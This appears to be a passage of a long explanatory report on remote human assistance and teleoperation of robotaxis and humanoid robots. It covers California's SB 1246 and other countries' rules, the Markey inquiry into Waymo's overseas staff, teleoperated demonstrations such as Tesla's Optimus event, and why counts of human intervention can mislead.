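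Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that an early version of the bill imposed the same requirements on remote drivers and remote assistants, although they do very different tasks. The final law largely meets that objection. Its introductory findings still say that anyone "providing remote input" must be in the United States because of latency, but the binding sections require this only of remote drivers. The findings also mention the displacement of transport workers, so safety was not the legislature's only concern.

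The location rule therefore changes little for the companies that replied to Markey. Tesla already employs its remote drivers in Texas and California. Waymo denies using remote drivers, and the staff who may use its 2 mph tool are all in the United States, so Waymo would comply even if a court classed the tool as remote driving. Its assistants in the Philippines can keep working from there. The rule mainly stops companies from moving remote driving abroad later.

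Parts of the statute are unclear. Infobae describes the licence as US-issued, but the statute requires only that it be valid in California. The DMV accepted foreign licences under its own regulations, so a remote driver who works in the United States might be able to use one.

The statute also defines a remote driver as someone who performs part or all of the "dynamic driving task fallback", leaving out the ordinary driving task that the DMV's definition includes. Read literally, it would not cover someone who drives a fully working car remotely for a whole trip, as Vay's drivers do. But this definition applies to the chapter on technicians and emergencies, and the location rule is in a different chapter. A court could use the DMV's broader definition for the location rule, and the legislature probably intended that.

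### Duties when a car blocks the road

SB 1246 makes bigger changes to the rules for stuck vehicles. In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, Conklin (2026) argued on behalf of California's cities that existing law did not require companies to send anyone to the scene, which could leave the problem to local emergency crews. From July 2028, a company must immediately send a local technician when it learns that one of its vehicles has crashed or is obstructing traffic and needs help on site, or when an emergency official requests one. The technician must be authorized and able to drive or tow the vehicle away. The DMV must adopt response-time guidelines by the same date.

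A city or county can sue for up to $5,000 for each breach of the dispatch rules, and up to $10,000 for each commercial vehicle that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports the 30-minute limit, but under the statute the 30 minutes start only when an official requests a technician. If a robotaxi blocks a fire engine at noon and the crew spends ten minutes trying to get remote staff to move it before requesting a technician, the larger penalty applies only if the car is still in the way after 12:40. A patient waiting for an ambulance could die long before then, so the penalty encourages companies to keep technicians nearby but does little to prevent delays in the first few minutes.

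Since July 2026, companies have had to answer a dedicated emergency phone line within 30 seconds. Each car that carries passengers must also have a voice link that connects an official beside it to a remote operator within 30 seconds. If an official orders vehicles to avoid an area, the company must pass the order to its fleet within two minutes. The San Francisco power cut showed the need for such limits. The Assembly committee reports that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times that day, and that dispatchers called the company 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

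SB 1246 adds a duty to have enough staff to respond "immediately" to every call for remote support, and enough network capacity for the peak number of simultaneous sessions, which the company estimates itself. The law does not define "immediately", and no company with a limited number of agents can guarantee that nobody will ever wait. In the earlier staffing example, about one request in 200 waited even on a normal day. The law also excuses slow responses caused by a wider failure of the mobile network. A power cut that overwhelms the agents may disable phone masts too, so it could be hard to establish whether the company had too few staff.

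If a car has no steering wheel or pedals, like Zoox's, a police officer cannot get in and drive it, as one did with the Waymo in Austin. SB 1246 therefore requires that remote staff be able to shut such a car down, move it as an official directs, or put it into neutral so that officials can push it. The DMV cannot allow a company to deploy a commercial vehicle that fails this requirement.

Waymo and Zoox have said they will comply with the law, according to Infobae.

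### What companies must report

California's regulations require companies to report each "immobilization", including how long the vehicle was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency crew. An immobilization occurs when a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, either on the spot or remotely. A company must therefore report a ten-minute stop in a traffic lane if a remote driver then moves the car, but apparently not if the car drives on by itself after waiting for a remote assistant's advice. As a result, the reports could make a company that relies on remote assistance look better than one that relies on remote driving.

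SB 1246 will partly fill this gap. It requires quarterly records of obstructions, immobilisations and technicians' response times, and the DMV must publish summary statistics for each company.

Police can also issue a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 July 2026, while the Assembly committee gives 1 January. The July date is more plausible because the DMV finalised the rules only in April. The notice goes to the manufacturer, whether the software or a remote assistant made the mistake. The manufacturer must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer reports a clear danger of injury.

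The notice carries no fine, and the Assembly committee found it unclear what the DMV would do with the notice. The DMV could previously only suspend or revoke a permit, but it can now also reduce a company's fleet, restrict its hours or roads, or require a person in the vehicle.

### Texas and the federal government

Texas regulates the company more than its remote staff. Under SB 2807, passed in 2025, a company needs state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially, and the state began enforcing this on 28 May 2026. The company must certify, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition, and must provide a plan for emergency crews. An older Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system (ADS) as the vehicle's operator for traffic offences and requires no licensed human operator while the ADS is driving. Under that law,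 a remote assistant whose wrong answer sends a car past a school bus, as happened in Austin, is not the operator.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey noted that no federal standards govern remote assistance. However, Zoox told Markey in a letter that NHTSA's exemption for its robotaxis expressly permits remote guidance and comes with training and reporting requirements. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require developers to prepare a safety case if enacted.

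### Rules in other countries

Britain, Germany and China also distinguish between the person who helps a vehicle and whoever is responsible for its driving, but they assign that responsibility differently.

| Place | Legal status | Who is responsible while the ADS drives | What the rules require of remote staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | DMV rules adopted in April 2026; SB 1246 takes effect in July 2028 | The manufacturer receives notices of traffic violations | A valid licence; from 2028, remote drivers must be in the United States |
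| Texas | Authorisation compulsory since May 2026 | The owner of the ADS, for traffic offences | No licensed human operator needed while the ADS drives |
| Britain | Act passed in May 2024; full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 | The company that obtained authorisation for the vehicle, and a licensed operator if nobody on board is in charge | The operator must oversee trips and respond to problems |
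| Germany | Driverless-vehicle law in force since 2021; remote-driving rules since December 2025 | The vehicle's keeper is liable for damage | A technical supervisor for driverless vehicles; a remote driver has a driver's duties |
| Shenzhen, China | In force since August 2022 | The vehicle's owner or manager | National guidelines recommend at least one remote operator for every three driverless taxis |

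Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle does not travel autonomously if someone is watching it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. A robotaxi would therefore not count as autonomous while a remote employee was watching, ready to stop the car. A remote assistant who waits for requests would not affect the vehicle's status. The Act leaves much of the detail to later regulations, and the government brought forward permits for small-scale passenger pilots to spring 2026.

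Germany regulates remote supervision and remote driving separately. Its 2021 law requires each driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, who does not have to watch it constantly. Remote driving became legal under another regulation on 1 December 2025, for a five-year trial period and only in approved areas. That arrangement suits a company such as Vay, which checks each area before its drivers work there.

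In Shenzhen, the owner or manager of a driverless car is responsible for its traffic violations and crashes, but can then seek compensation from the manufacturer if a defect caused them. In 2023, China's transport ministry published a staffing guideline of one remote assistant for every three vehicles. Pony.ai said in 2025 that one assistant could monitor up to 20 vehicles, which suggests that not every city holds companies to the guideline. A fixed ratio can also require too many staff for cars that rarely need help and too few for cars that often do.

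A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving would give countries a common way to approve vehicles. It would require manufacturers to have a safety management system, present a safety case and monitor their vehicles in use. A UN working party adopted the draft in January 2026 and sent it for a vote in June. UN vehicle regulations bind only the countries that apply them, and national traffic law still determines who counts as the driver and which licence a remote worker needs.

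### Voluntary standards and what an audit can confirm

In the United States, the companies themselves have written the most specific guidance on remote assistance. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group run by an affiliate of SAE, published this guidance as a best practice in 2023. Interiano wrote that Aurora, a member, "led the charge" to create the document's definitions because it wanted to distinguish assistance from remote control. The document distinguishes assistance from driving in the same way as SAE's standard, and adds guidance on training and on how assistants should respond to requests.

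BSI Flex 1887, a guide from the British standards body, covers the human factors of remote operation, or how the design of the work affects the people who do it. Like the AVSC document, it is voluntary unless a regulator or contract requires it.

TÜV SÜD used the AVSC document as the standard for its 2025 audit of Waymo. Waymo believes it was the first company to undergo such an audit. TÜV SÜD is independent of Waymo, but companies with an interest in the result helped write the standard.

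An audit like this can establish that a training course exists, that agents have passed their tests, and that the software does not let them steer. The last check is especially useful because outsiders cannot see what an agent's tools do. But an agent can follow every procedure and still misread a picture. Waymo announced the audit in November 2025, two months before its agent gave a wrong answer about the school bus in Austin.

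Watching agents work for a few days would reveal only frequent mistakes. If auditors watched 300 answers and all were correct, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence, which would be too high for questions about school buses. To measure rarer errors, an auditor would need to check thousands of recorded answers against what was on the road. Waymo logs every interaction, so such an audit should be possible. Waymo's description of the TÜV SÜD audit gives no error rate.

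### The dispute over Waymo's staff in the Philippines

On 3 February 2026, Senator Markey sent seven companies 14 questions about their remote staff. At a Senate hearing that month, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed that some of the company's assistants work in the Philippines. Markey's office later reported that none of the other six companies uses remote staff abroad, and that all seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. The office called Waymo's practice risky because of concerns about delay, security and licensing.

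Waymo replied that physical distance affects latency much less than the route data takes through the network. It pointed out that its US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. Markey's office answered that, by Waymo's own figures, latency is two-thirds higher for its centres abroad than for its US centres, a difference of 100 ms.

Physics supports Markey's office on this point. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the Philippines are about 11,000 kilometres from San Francisco, so distance alone adds about 55 ms each way, more than half of the difference. A thousand miles adds only 8 ms, which explains why Waymo's US centres can have the same latency. The extra delay from the Philippines adds little to the seconds that an assistant already takes to answer, so it does not make remote assistance dangerous. It would matter far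 more if Waymo's staff there drove the cars, which SB 1246 will forbid in California.

Markey's concern about security is harder to dismiss. His office argues that foreign laws may apply to centres abroad in place of US rules on cybersecurity and data protection. Waymo's letter lists encrypted connections, company-managed devices, hardware-based login checks, restricted entry and a ban on personal electronics. These measures make it harder for an outsider to break in or for an agent to take data, but they do not settle what happens if a foreign authority demands access. Waymo also relies on the ADS to refuse unsafe guidance, but the school-bus case suggests it can accept a false answer. A dishonest agent could exploit this in any country, though a company may find it harder to investigate or prosecute one abroad.

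The licensing dispute concerns what agents know about American roads. Waymo's staff in the Philippines need a local licence, good English and a clean driving record, and they must pass a test on each kind of request they handle. Markey's office argues that a foreign licence cannot replace a US driving test because road rules differ. It acknowledges one exception among the other companies, Motional, which employs a few agents who could not get a licence because of a physical disability.

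A US licence shows that its holder once passed a general test, usually in one state, so an agent licensed in Michigan may not have been tested on the law in Texas or California. Waymo's task-specific tests could be more relevant if they are demanding enough, but the company has not published their content or pass rates. The agent who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus was in Michigan, but one error is not enough to tell whether Waymo's agents in the United States are more or less reliable than those in the Philippines.

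Waymo already measures whether its agents answer correctly, and it could provide better evidence by comparing their accuracy in each country on the same kinds of question. If its staff in the Philippines performed as well as its American staff, the argument for requiring a US licence would be much weaker, though the legal questions about foreign access would remain.

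## What does a demonstration with a remote operator show?

A company that uses remote drivers in California has to tell the DMV which driving tasks those drivers perform. People who watch a robot on stage or in a video rarely get such an account, so they have to judge for themselves how much of the work the robot did.

Suppose a robot pours a drink in front of an audience while a remote operator watches the glass through the robot's cameras, moves the arm and decides when to stop. This doesn't show that the robot can pour drinks by itself, though the audience may naturally think it does. It also doesn't show that the robot would usually succeed or could do the same in another room, because any reliability or adaptability the audience saw came largely from the operator.

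A robot that works without an operator may still be unreliable. If it succeeds in only 20% of attempts, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and its makers can publish that attempt. One success also doesn't show that the robot will work in new places. AI Directory cites a comparison by Sergey Levine, a researcher at UC Berkeley: developers can stage a single pour of wine without much trouble, but a robot that copes with unfamiliar bottles, glasses and kitchens is far more difficult to build.

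A humanlike body makes these mistakes more tempting. Jonathan Hurst, co-founder of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, says in Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that people assume a dancing robot can do whatever a dancing person can. He adds that many start-ups exploit this assumption to raise money.

### What the operator does not supply

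A robot's successful pour is evidence of what its hardware can do, whether a person or software was in control. The ALOHA operators' work was the same kind of evidence. Any other conclusion from the pour depends on what the operator did.

| What the operator supplied | What the demonstration can't show | What it can still show |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, such as pointing out the glass | That the software recognises objects | That the software can plan and carry out the movement |
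| Decisions, such as whom to serve | That the software chooses sensibly | That the software can do a chosen task |
| Movement of the arms and hands | That the software can do the task | That the joints, hands, cameras and control link are good enough |
| Speech | That the software can hold a conversation | That the audio link works |

Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, published a video of an openly teleoperated demonstration in November 2026. Operators wore sensors on their limbs and torso, and humanoid robots copied their punches, running and finger movements. In one scene, a robot copied an operator's somersault and landed on its feet. The operator supplied the movement, but the robot's own controller almost certainly had to adjust it to keep the robot upright, so the video is good evidence about the robot's joints and balance.

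The evidence about the link between the operator and the robot is weaker. Unitree advertised a minimum latency of 80 ms and a maximum "synchronization rate" of 99.8%. UA.News' *Unitree Robotics' Chinese humanoid robot, the Embodied Avatar V3.0 Guardian* (2026) explains that these figures come from different modes, one with 80 ms of latency and a rate of 99.5%, and the other with about 100 ms and 99.8%. Unitree has not disclosed how it measured latency or the synchronization rate.

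### Tesla's "We, Robot" event

Tesla unveiled its Cybercab robotaxi on 10 October 2024 at "We, Robot", a show at the Warner Bros. studio lot near Los Angeles. Elon Musk had asked only about three weeks earlier for the company's Optimus humanoids to take part, according to a source cited in *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star.

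The robots walked out and danced. Some then served drinks at booths, while others mingled with guests, posed for selfies, gave high fives and played rock-paper-scissors. Tesla engineer Milan Kovac said about 20 robots were active at all times, according to Benzinga's *Tesla Engineer Admits Optimus Robots Were 'Human Assisted To Some Extent'*.

At an event where the other main attraction was a self-driving car, Musk told the crowd that the Optimus robots would "walk among you". He said Optimus could babysit children, walk a dog, mow a lawn and fetch groceries, and might eventually cost $20,000–30,000. He did not mention operators, and according to PC Gamer (2024), he never said on stage that the robots were autonomous.

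When a guest asked, at least one operator replied through the robot, "Today I'm assisted by a human. I'm not yet fully autonomous," according to a video quoted in *Elon Musk's Optimus bot stole the show at Tesla's robo-taxi unveil* (Hetzner, 2024).

Bloomberg's sources said that employees had remotely overseen many of the robots' interactions with guests because the software was not ready in time. They also said that the robots used AI to walk without external control. Axios reported in *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* that Kovac later confirmed the robots had been "human assisted to some extent". Kovac did not list which functions the operators controlled.

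Christian Hubicki, a robotics expert, divided the functions in much the same way. In an interview summarised in *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024), he said that he and other roboticists could immediately tell from the robots' upper-body movements that people were controlling them. The speech also seemed to come from people, because each robot had a different voice and answered instantly, with gestures.

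The summary adds that nobody can teleoperate a robot's walking, because balance requires constant small adjustments. This is a good reason to think software kept the robots upright. But an operator can choose where a robot walks while software handles its balance. The published accounts do not make clear who chose the robots' paths through the crowd.

The robots performed the dance in a kind of glass box, and heise online's *We, Robots* says it is unclear how far they could have done so without human help. The dance may have been a pre-programmed routine, which robots can perform without an operator but also without understanding what is happening nearby.

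Hetzner wrote that the robots showed no true artificial intelligence at all. If Bloomberg's sources are right about the walking, that goes too far.

### Was it still a good demonstration of the hardware?

Tesla's defenders argued that the demonstration still had value. Omar Qazi, a Tesla influencer, accepted that people were moving the robots like puppets, but challenged critics to build a robot that could walk through a crowded event without hurting anyone. Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, said the event demonstrated "degrees of freedom and agility", meaning how many ways the robots' joints could move and how nimbly.

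This defence is largely right about the hardware. People had to carry an Optimus prototype onto the stage in 2022, but in 2024 the robots walked among guests and handled cups. None of them fell, according to the summary of Hubicki's interview.

One evening can't establish that a robot is safe around people, though. If 20 robots each spent three hours among the guests without falling, the true rate could still be as high as one fall per 20 robot-hours, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a household robot active for two hours a day would fall about every ten days.

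The defence doesn't support what Musk said Optimus would do. An owner who buys a robot to babysit needs it to recognise danger and decide what to do, and people seem to have made most such decisions at the event. Hubicki said the main question was how Tesla compared with its competitors in autonomy, and that hiding the operators made the company look years ahead of where it was. The investor Gene Munster admitted he had been "fooled", although he still thought the event gave a glimpse of the robots' potential.

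Munster's second point has some merit. If operators can do a task through a robot, its software may be able to learn the task from recordings of them. The roboticist Benjie Holson told Scientific American that he had expected robots to need a sense of force to spread peanut butter or insert a key, but Physical Intelligence's robots learned both tasks from demonstrations without force sensing.

But a robot's success under teleoperation does not predict how long it will take to learn the task or how reliably it will then perform it, as ALOHA's trouble with the cable tie showed.

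A week after the event, Tesla released a video of Optimus walking around one of its facilities, and stated in the video's text that the robot was exploring unseen spaces autonomously using its onboard computer. This was a clearer claim about who was in control, but the video didn't show how many attempts Tesla had made, and it covered only some of what the robots had done at the party.

### The fall in Miami

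In December 2025, an Optimus robot was handing out water bottles at a Tesla event in Miami called "Autonomy Visualized". It knocked some bottles off a desk, raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. People who saw the video online suggested that the robot had copied a remote operator taking off a VR headset.

Nobody had confirmed this a few days later, when Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the cause of the fall was unknown. Tesla had not immediately answered Fortune's questions.

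The gesture fits the headset theory well, and Tesla had used remote operators at an earlier event. But Tesla has also trained its robots with workers wearing headsets. If some recordings continued until a worker took the headset off, software trained on them could have reproduced the movement without an operator. This is also speculation, but because it is possible, the gesture alone can't establish that an operator was controlling the robot.

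The fall is better evidence about balance. Whether the command came from an operator or from software, the robot's controller failed to keep it upright.

In October 2025, Musk wrote that a video of Optimus practising martial arts was "AI, not tele-operated", and he said that nobody controlled the robot when it did kung fu with the actor Jared Leto at a film premiere. Both statements could be true whether the robot was responding to Leto or performing rehearsed moves.

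### The Mobile ALOHA videos

In January 2024, Stanford researchers released videos of a robot cooking and doing housework. *Mobile ALOHA* (Fu, Zhao and Finn, 2024) describes the robot as a pair of ALOHA arms on a wheeled base, built for about $32,000. The operator stands behind it, tied to the base at the waist, and moves the arms with both hands and pushes the base by walking.

An operator used the robot to cook a three-course meal, clean a public bathroom and do laundry. The Decoder's *Watch a low-cost, all-purpose robot fry shrimp autonomously* (2024) reports that Zipeng Fu also filmed the robot doing chores in his home and said it was teleoperated "for now". The researchers separately presented the tasks that the robot had learned to do by itself, with success rates.

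| Task done autonomously | Whole-task success | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping up spilled wine | 95% | 20 |
| Calling and entering a lift | 95% | 20 |
| Putting a pot in a cabinet | 85% | 20 |
| Giving a high five | 85% | 20 |
| Rinsing a pan | 80% | 20 |
| Pushing in chairs | 80% | 20 |
| Cooking and serving a shrimp | 40% | 5 |

Despite the labels, the two kinds of result became mixed up. South China Morning Post's *Stanford students win hearts in China with US$32,000 household robot* reported that the video of the three-course meal had gone viral, and that the robot could cook shrimp with a success rate of at least 80%. In the paper, the robot succeeded in two of five attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Stanford Engineering's *Meet the robot that learned to sauté shrimp* later pointed out that some tasks in the videos were not autonomous.

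The autonomous results are much stronger evidence about the software than the three-course meal, although the meal is more impressive to watch. The researchers also tested whether the robot could succeed by replaying an operator's recorded movements with the objects back in the same places. It never completed a whole task this way, because of small errors in how its base moved. So when the robot succeeded autonomously, its software must have been using the cameras to correct its movements.

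There was some evidence that the skills carried over to new situations. The operators had demonstrated pushing in three chairs, and the robot also pushed in a fourth and fifth in most attempts. But the tests mostly took place where the robot had trained, with changes to the objects' placement and the starting positions, so they don't show that it could cook a shrimp in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### When hiding the operator is legitimate

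Researchers sometimes hide an operator to study how people would behave with a machine that nobody has built yet. They call this the Wizard of Oz method, after the novel in which a wizard turns out to be a man working a machine behind a curtain. *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz* (Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves, 2020) traces early uses to the 1970s and 1980s, including a "listening typewriter" that appeared to take dictation.

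One study examined how laboratory workers would give spoken orders to a robot vacuum cleaner. The researchers told 21 participants that the robot was voice-controlled. One researcher explained each cleaning task, while another sat in the room with a laptop, apparently observing. The second researcher listened to the participant's orders, drove the robot and chose its replies.

The deception was justified because the study was about the participants' choice of words. The study could not have shown that the robot understood speech, and the researchers did not use it as evidence of that. A university ethics committee approved the study, and the researchers told their readers how it worked. *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2024) adds that researchers must properly debrief participants they have deceived.

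The same method can also be used outdoors. In *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025), one hidden researcher drove a robot along a street to a place where it would appear to be stuck, and another controlled the text it displayed. The researchers then interviewed passers-by who had helped the robot.

A hidden operator can distort experiments on how people react to a robot. An operator who understands every mumbled order makes the robot seem more capable than any real product would be, so participants may react to a machine that nobody can build. Laurel Riek reviewed 54 of these experiments from 2001 to 2011 and found that only two (3.7%) reported measuring the operator's errors.

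According to *Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable* (2026), the method was originally meant to help developers replace the operator. They would collect data from the early system, write software to do part of the operator's job, and check that the whole system worked as well as before. The process was complete only when no operator remained. A robot company could fairly describe its own teleoperation as a way of developing software. But guests at a product launch are trying to judge the product, so the company needs to tell them about the operator during the launch.

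### An empty driving seat

Guests at "We, Robot" also took short rides in Tesla's vehicles, which The Star reports drove autonomously, with no human controlling them. The rides took place on a private film lot, where, heise online notes, Tesla needed no permit. They were evidence that the cars could follow a route there, but not that they could handle city traffic.

An empty driving seat in a robotaxi shows only that nobody is driving from that seat. A remote driver could be steering, or a remote assistant could be choosing a path around an obstacle. Someone in the passenger seat may also be ready to stop the car, as Tesla's monitors were in Austin. Passengers can't reliably tell from the ride whether the car is driving itself. *Magic in Human-Robot Interaction (HRI)* (2025) refers to Wizard of Oz experiments in which people manually drove cars that passengers believed were autonomous.

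If a remote driver controlled the car, the ride would still show that its steering and brakes responded to electronic commands and that the connection was good enough for that trip. If the software drove but a remote assistant answered a question, the ride would show that the software could steer, brake and follow the road, but not that it could have finished the trip without help.

The size of a service can provide evidence about remote operation that a single ride can't. Waymo's staffing figures, for example, rule out remote driving of most of its cars, although they don't show how safely the software drives.

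### Five questions to ask

Anyone trying to judge a demonstration can ask its makers the following questions.

1. **Who controlled each function?** Balance, route, hands, speech and the choice of task need separate answers. At "We, Robot", software reportedly handled the walking while people handled most of the conversation.
2. **How many attempts did they make?** The count should include the failures and any attempts they cut from the video.
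3. **Was the scene new to the machine?** A visitor could move the objects or bring different ones. This also helps to distinguish software that responds to its surroundings from a rehearsed routine.
4. **How often did people step in?** This includes remote advice and physical help, such as putting a dropped object back.
5. **Could someone cut the link?** A machine that carries on without any outside connection has no remote operator. One that stops may have lost its operator, or its designers may have made it stop for safety.

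Cutting the link also tests what happens when a connection fails by accident. At a Beijing robot show in August 2026, a humanoid lay on the floor thrashing its arms and legs while staff tried to shut it down. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) says the robot had reportedly lost its connection to a remote controller.

In early December 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed a humanoid military robot built by the state-owned arms company Norinco. It crawled, placed a dummy demolition charge, then knelt and waved three four-legged "robot wolves" forward. In a separate sequence, a reporter wore a motion-tracking suit and a humanoid copied her movements. Norinco's spokesman said the robot could also patrol autonomously, but nobody has independently verified that claim, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dévoile un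 robot soldat humanoïde qui dirige des chiens-robots* (2026).

The reporter controlled the arms, the squatting and the steps forward in her sequence. It is uncertain who or what controlled the crawling and the placing of the charge, because La Nouvelle Tribune treats the whole demonstration as relying on the suit, whereas The Korea Times' *China unveils humanoid military robot ahead of Zhuhai air show* (2026) mentions the suit only for her separate sequence. Antena 3's *China a prezentat soldatul robot umanoid* reports that she said the "brain" of humanoid robots was not yet developed enough.

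It is also unclear whether the wolves were responding to the wave. The humanoid carries a communications node that links it to other machines, so the order to advance may have reached them electronically, and the wave may have been added for the camera.

The accounts do not give the number of attempts the crew filmed or how often anyone stepped in. The robot performed on a Chinese weapons test range, and there is no sign that it was running the course for the first time. There is also no report that anyone cut the link to the operator to see how the robot would respond. That test matters a great deal for a military robot because an enemy would try to jam the link.

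The footage is therefore reasonable evidence that the robot's body can crawl, grip a tube and put it down, and that a person in a suit can direct a humanoid's movements at close range, but not that the robot can patrol by itself. The abilities it shows could already be useful for placing a charge while a soldier stays out of danger, if the link holds.

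## What do counts of human intervention reveal?

A company can choose among several counts of how often people step in, and counts from the same day can differ by a factor of several hundred. A small number may mean that the machine rarely needs help, or only that the company counted a rare kind of intervention.

### One day, six counts

In a hypothetical fleet of 100 robotaxis, 20 cars drive a total of 2,000 miles in one day with a safety driver at the wheel. The other 80 drive a total of 8,000 miles over 800 hours with no employee on board. The safety drivers take over four times. The driverless cars send 1,600 requests for remote assistance but resolve 1,200 of them before anyone answers. Agents answer the other 400, taking 30 seconds for each, and approve the car's plan in 300 cases and change it in 100. Two cars get stuck, and a remote driver spends three minutes moving each one.

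| What the company counts | Total for the day | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagements by safety drivers | 4 | One every 500 miles |
| Requests sent | 1,600 | One every 5 miles |
| Requests answered | 400 | One every 20 miles |
| Answers that changed the car's plan | 100 | One every 80 miles |
| Time agents spent answering | 200 minutes | 0.4% of driving time |
| Time under remote human control | 6 minutes | 0.01% of driving time |

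People controlled the company's driverless cars for one minute in 8,000, and the cars requested help every five miles. The company could truthfully cite the first figure, and a critic could truthfully cite the second. But the number of requests overstates how often the cars needed help, because they resolved three-quarters of those requests without human help.

The number of requests mostly reflects how readily the software sends them. Counting only the answers that changed the car's plan comes closer to measuring how much human judgment affects the driving, but it leaves out approvals, which can matter just as much if the car would have stayed put without them. Counting answers also doesn't separate good advice from bad, so the agent's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin would count the same as one that kept a car out of wet concrete.

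A disengagement switches the ADS off, whereas remote assistance leaves it on. A company that moves its staff from the driver's seat to remote assistance will therefore report far fewer disengagements, even if its software has not improved.

### What the companies would not say

Senator Markey asked seven companies for two of these figures: how often their vehicles used remote assistance, per mile or per trip, and what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan. None of them provided either figure. Interiano wrote only that the frequency "varies" for Aurora's trucks. Tesla's letter skips question 1(c), which asked about frequency.

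Waymo gave the fullest argument for refusing. It told Markey that the raw number of requests "is not material to understanding the performance of the ADS", partly because the rate keeps falling and partly because the ADS resolves most requests before an agent replies. It also called the figures trade secrets that would give competitors insight into its engineering progress and growth plans. May Mobility argued that companies do not measure assistance in a standard way, so their numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading".

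Waymo is right that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of performance, because a car designed to request help early may send more of them than one that takes more risks. But Markey had also asked how many sessions altered the plan. That count excludes requests that the ADS resolves by itself, so Waymo's objection doesn't apply to it. Waymo also cites the fall in requests per mile as a sign that its software is improving, so it can't reasonably call the number of requests immaterial.

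The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that companies making bold claims about safety should tell the public how often their cars rely on people, and that regulators need this information to understand the risks. The office goes too far when it treats the frequency of help as a measure of the cars' "true level of autonomy", because the same frequency could reflect cabin checks or wrong turns into oncoming traffic. May Mobility's objection is a good reason for a regulator to define the terms before companies publish their counts, but it does not justify keeping the counts secret after that. In a March 2026 press release, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he was preparing a bill with "robust reporting requirements" for remote assistance.

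The trade-secret argument is harder to assess from outside. A rival could learn something from a sudden drop in requests in one city. An annual total would reveal much less, and Waymo could easily produce one because it already tracks requests by city, time of day and mileage.

### Cruise's figures from 2023

Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, published assistance figures only after The New York Times had printed one. In early November 2023, the newspaper reported that workers "intervened to assist the company's vehicles every 2.5 to five miles", citing two people familiar with the operation. A post on the Nexa (2023) mailing list quotes the passage and summarises it as showing that the cars needed constant remote checks.

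Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied in a Hacker News comment that Teslarati quotes. He said that the Times's figure was how often the cars *initiated* a session, that the cars resolved many of these before a person had looked, and that many others were quick requests for confirmation. According to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*, Vogt said the cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time on average in complex urban environments. A spokesperson then told CNBC that a session typically occurred every four to five miles.

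The spokesperson's figure of four to five miles lies within the Times's range, although Teslarati presented it as a correction. The disagreement was over wording, since the Times described people intervening and Vogt described cars requesting help.

The two company figures are consistent. If the cars averaged 10 mph, which is a guess, they took 24–30 minutes to cover four to five miles. 2–4% of that time is about 30–70 seconds per session. Since many sessions ended within seconds, others must have lasted several minutes. Vogt mentioned such longer sessions, in which staff guided a car through a tricky situation.

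Cruise never said how many requests a person answered or how many answers changed the car's plan, so even this unusually open account covers only two of the table's six rows. It also describes only one company's cars in 2023 and is weak evidence about any fleet running now.

### Motional's 90% and 6%

Motional told Markey that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 helped a car get around an unusual static obstacle. By March 2026, after improvements in changing lanes and avoiding obstacles, the share was about 6%. This share doesn't measure how often remote interactions occurred.

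Suppose that Motional's cars made 1,000 requests over some distance in 2022, of which 900 concerned obstacles and 100 concerned other things. At least three different histories would produce the later share over the same distance:

| What happened to other requests | Obstacle requests now | Other requests now | Total now |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stayed the same | 6 | 100 | 106 |
| They rose until the total was back at its old level | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
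| They rose far more, while obstacle requests did not fall | 900 | 14,100 | 15,000 |

The bottom row is very unlikely, given what Motional says about its software, but the percentages alone don't rule it out. They do show that obstacle requests became much rarer relative to other requests. There were nine obstacle requests for each request of another kind in 2022 and about one for every 16 in 2026, a roughly 140-fold drop. Whether the cars now need less help overall depends on the total, which Motional did not give.

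The people on board also make the figure harder to interpret. Markey's office describes Motional's vehicles as typically operating with in-person supervision. If a safety driver steers around a parked lorry, the remote agent may not receive a request, and neither percentage would include the driver's help.

### California's disengagement reports

For more than a decade, the best-known public count came from California, which from 2014 required companies testing automated vehicles to report their disengagements every year. Under the legal definition given by the California Assembly Transportation Committee, a disengagement occurred when the autonomous mode was deactivated because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. For driverless vehicles, it occurred when the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required deactivation.

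*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) analysed 6,584 of these reports from 21 manufacturers. Each report listed the date, the vehicle, the type of road, whether a driver was present, who or what initiated the disengagement (the system, a test driver, a remote operator or a passenger) and a written description of the cause. None had a field for what would have happened if nobody had acted.

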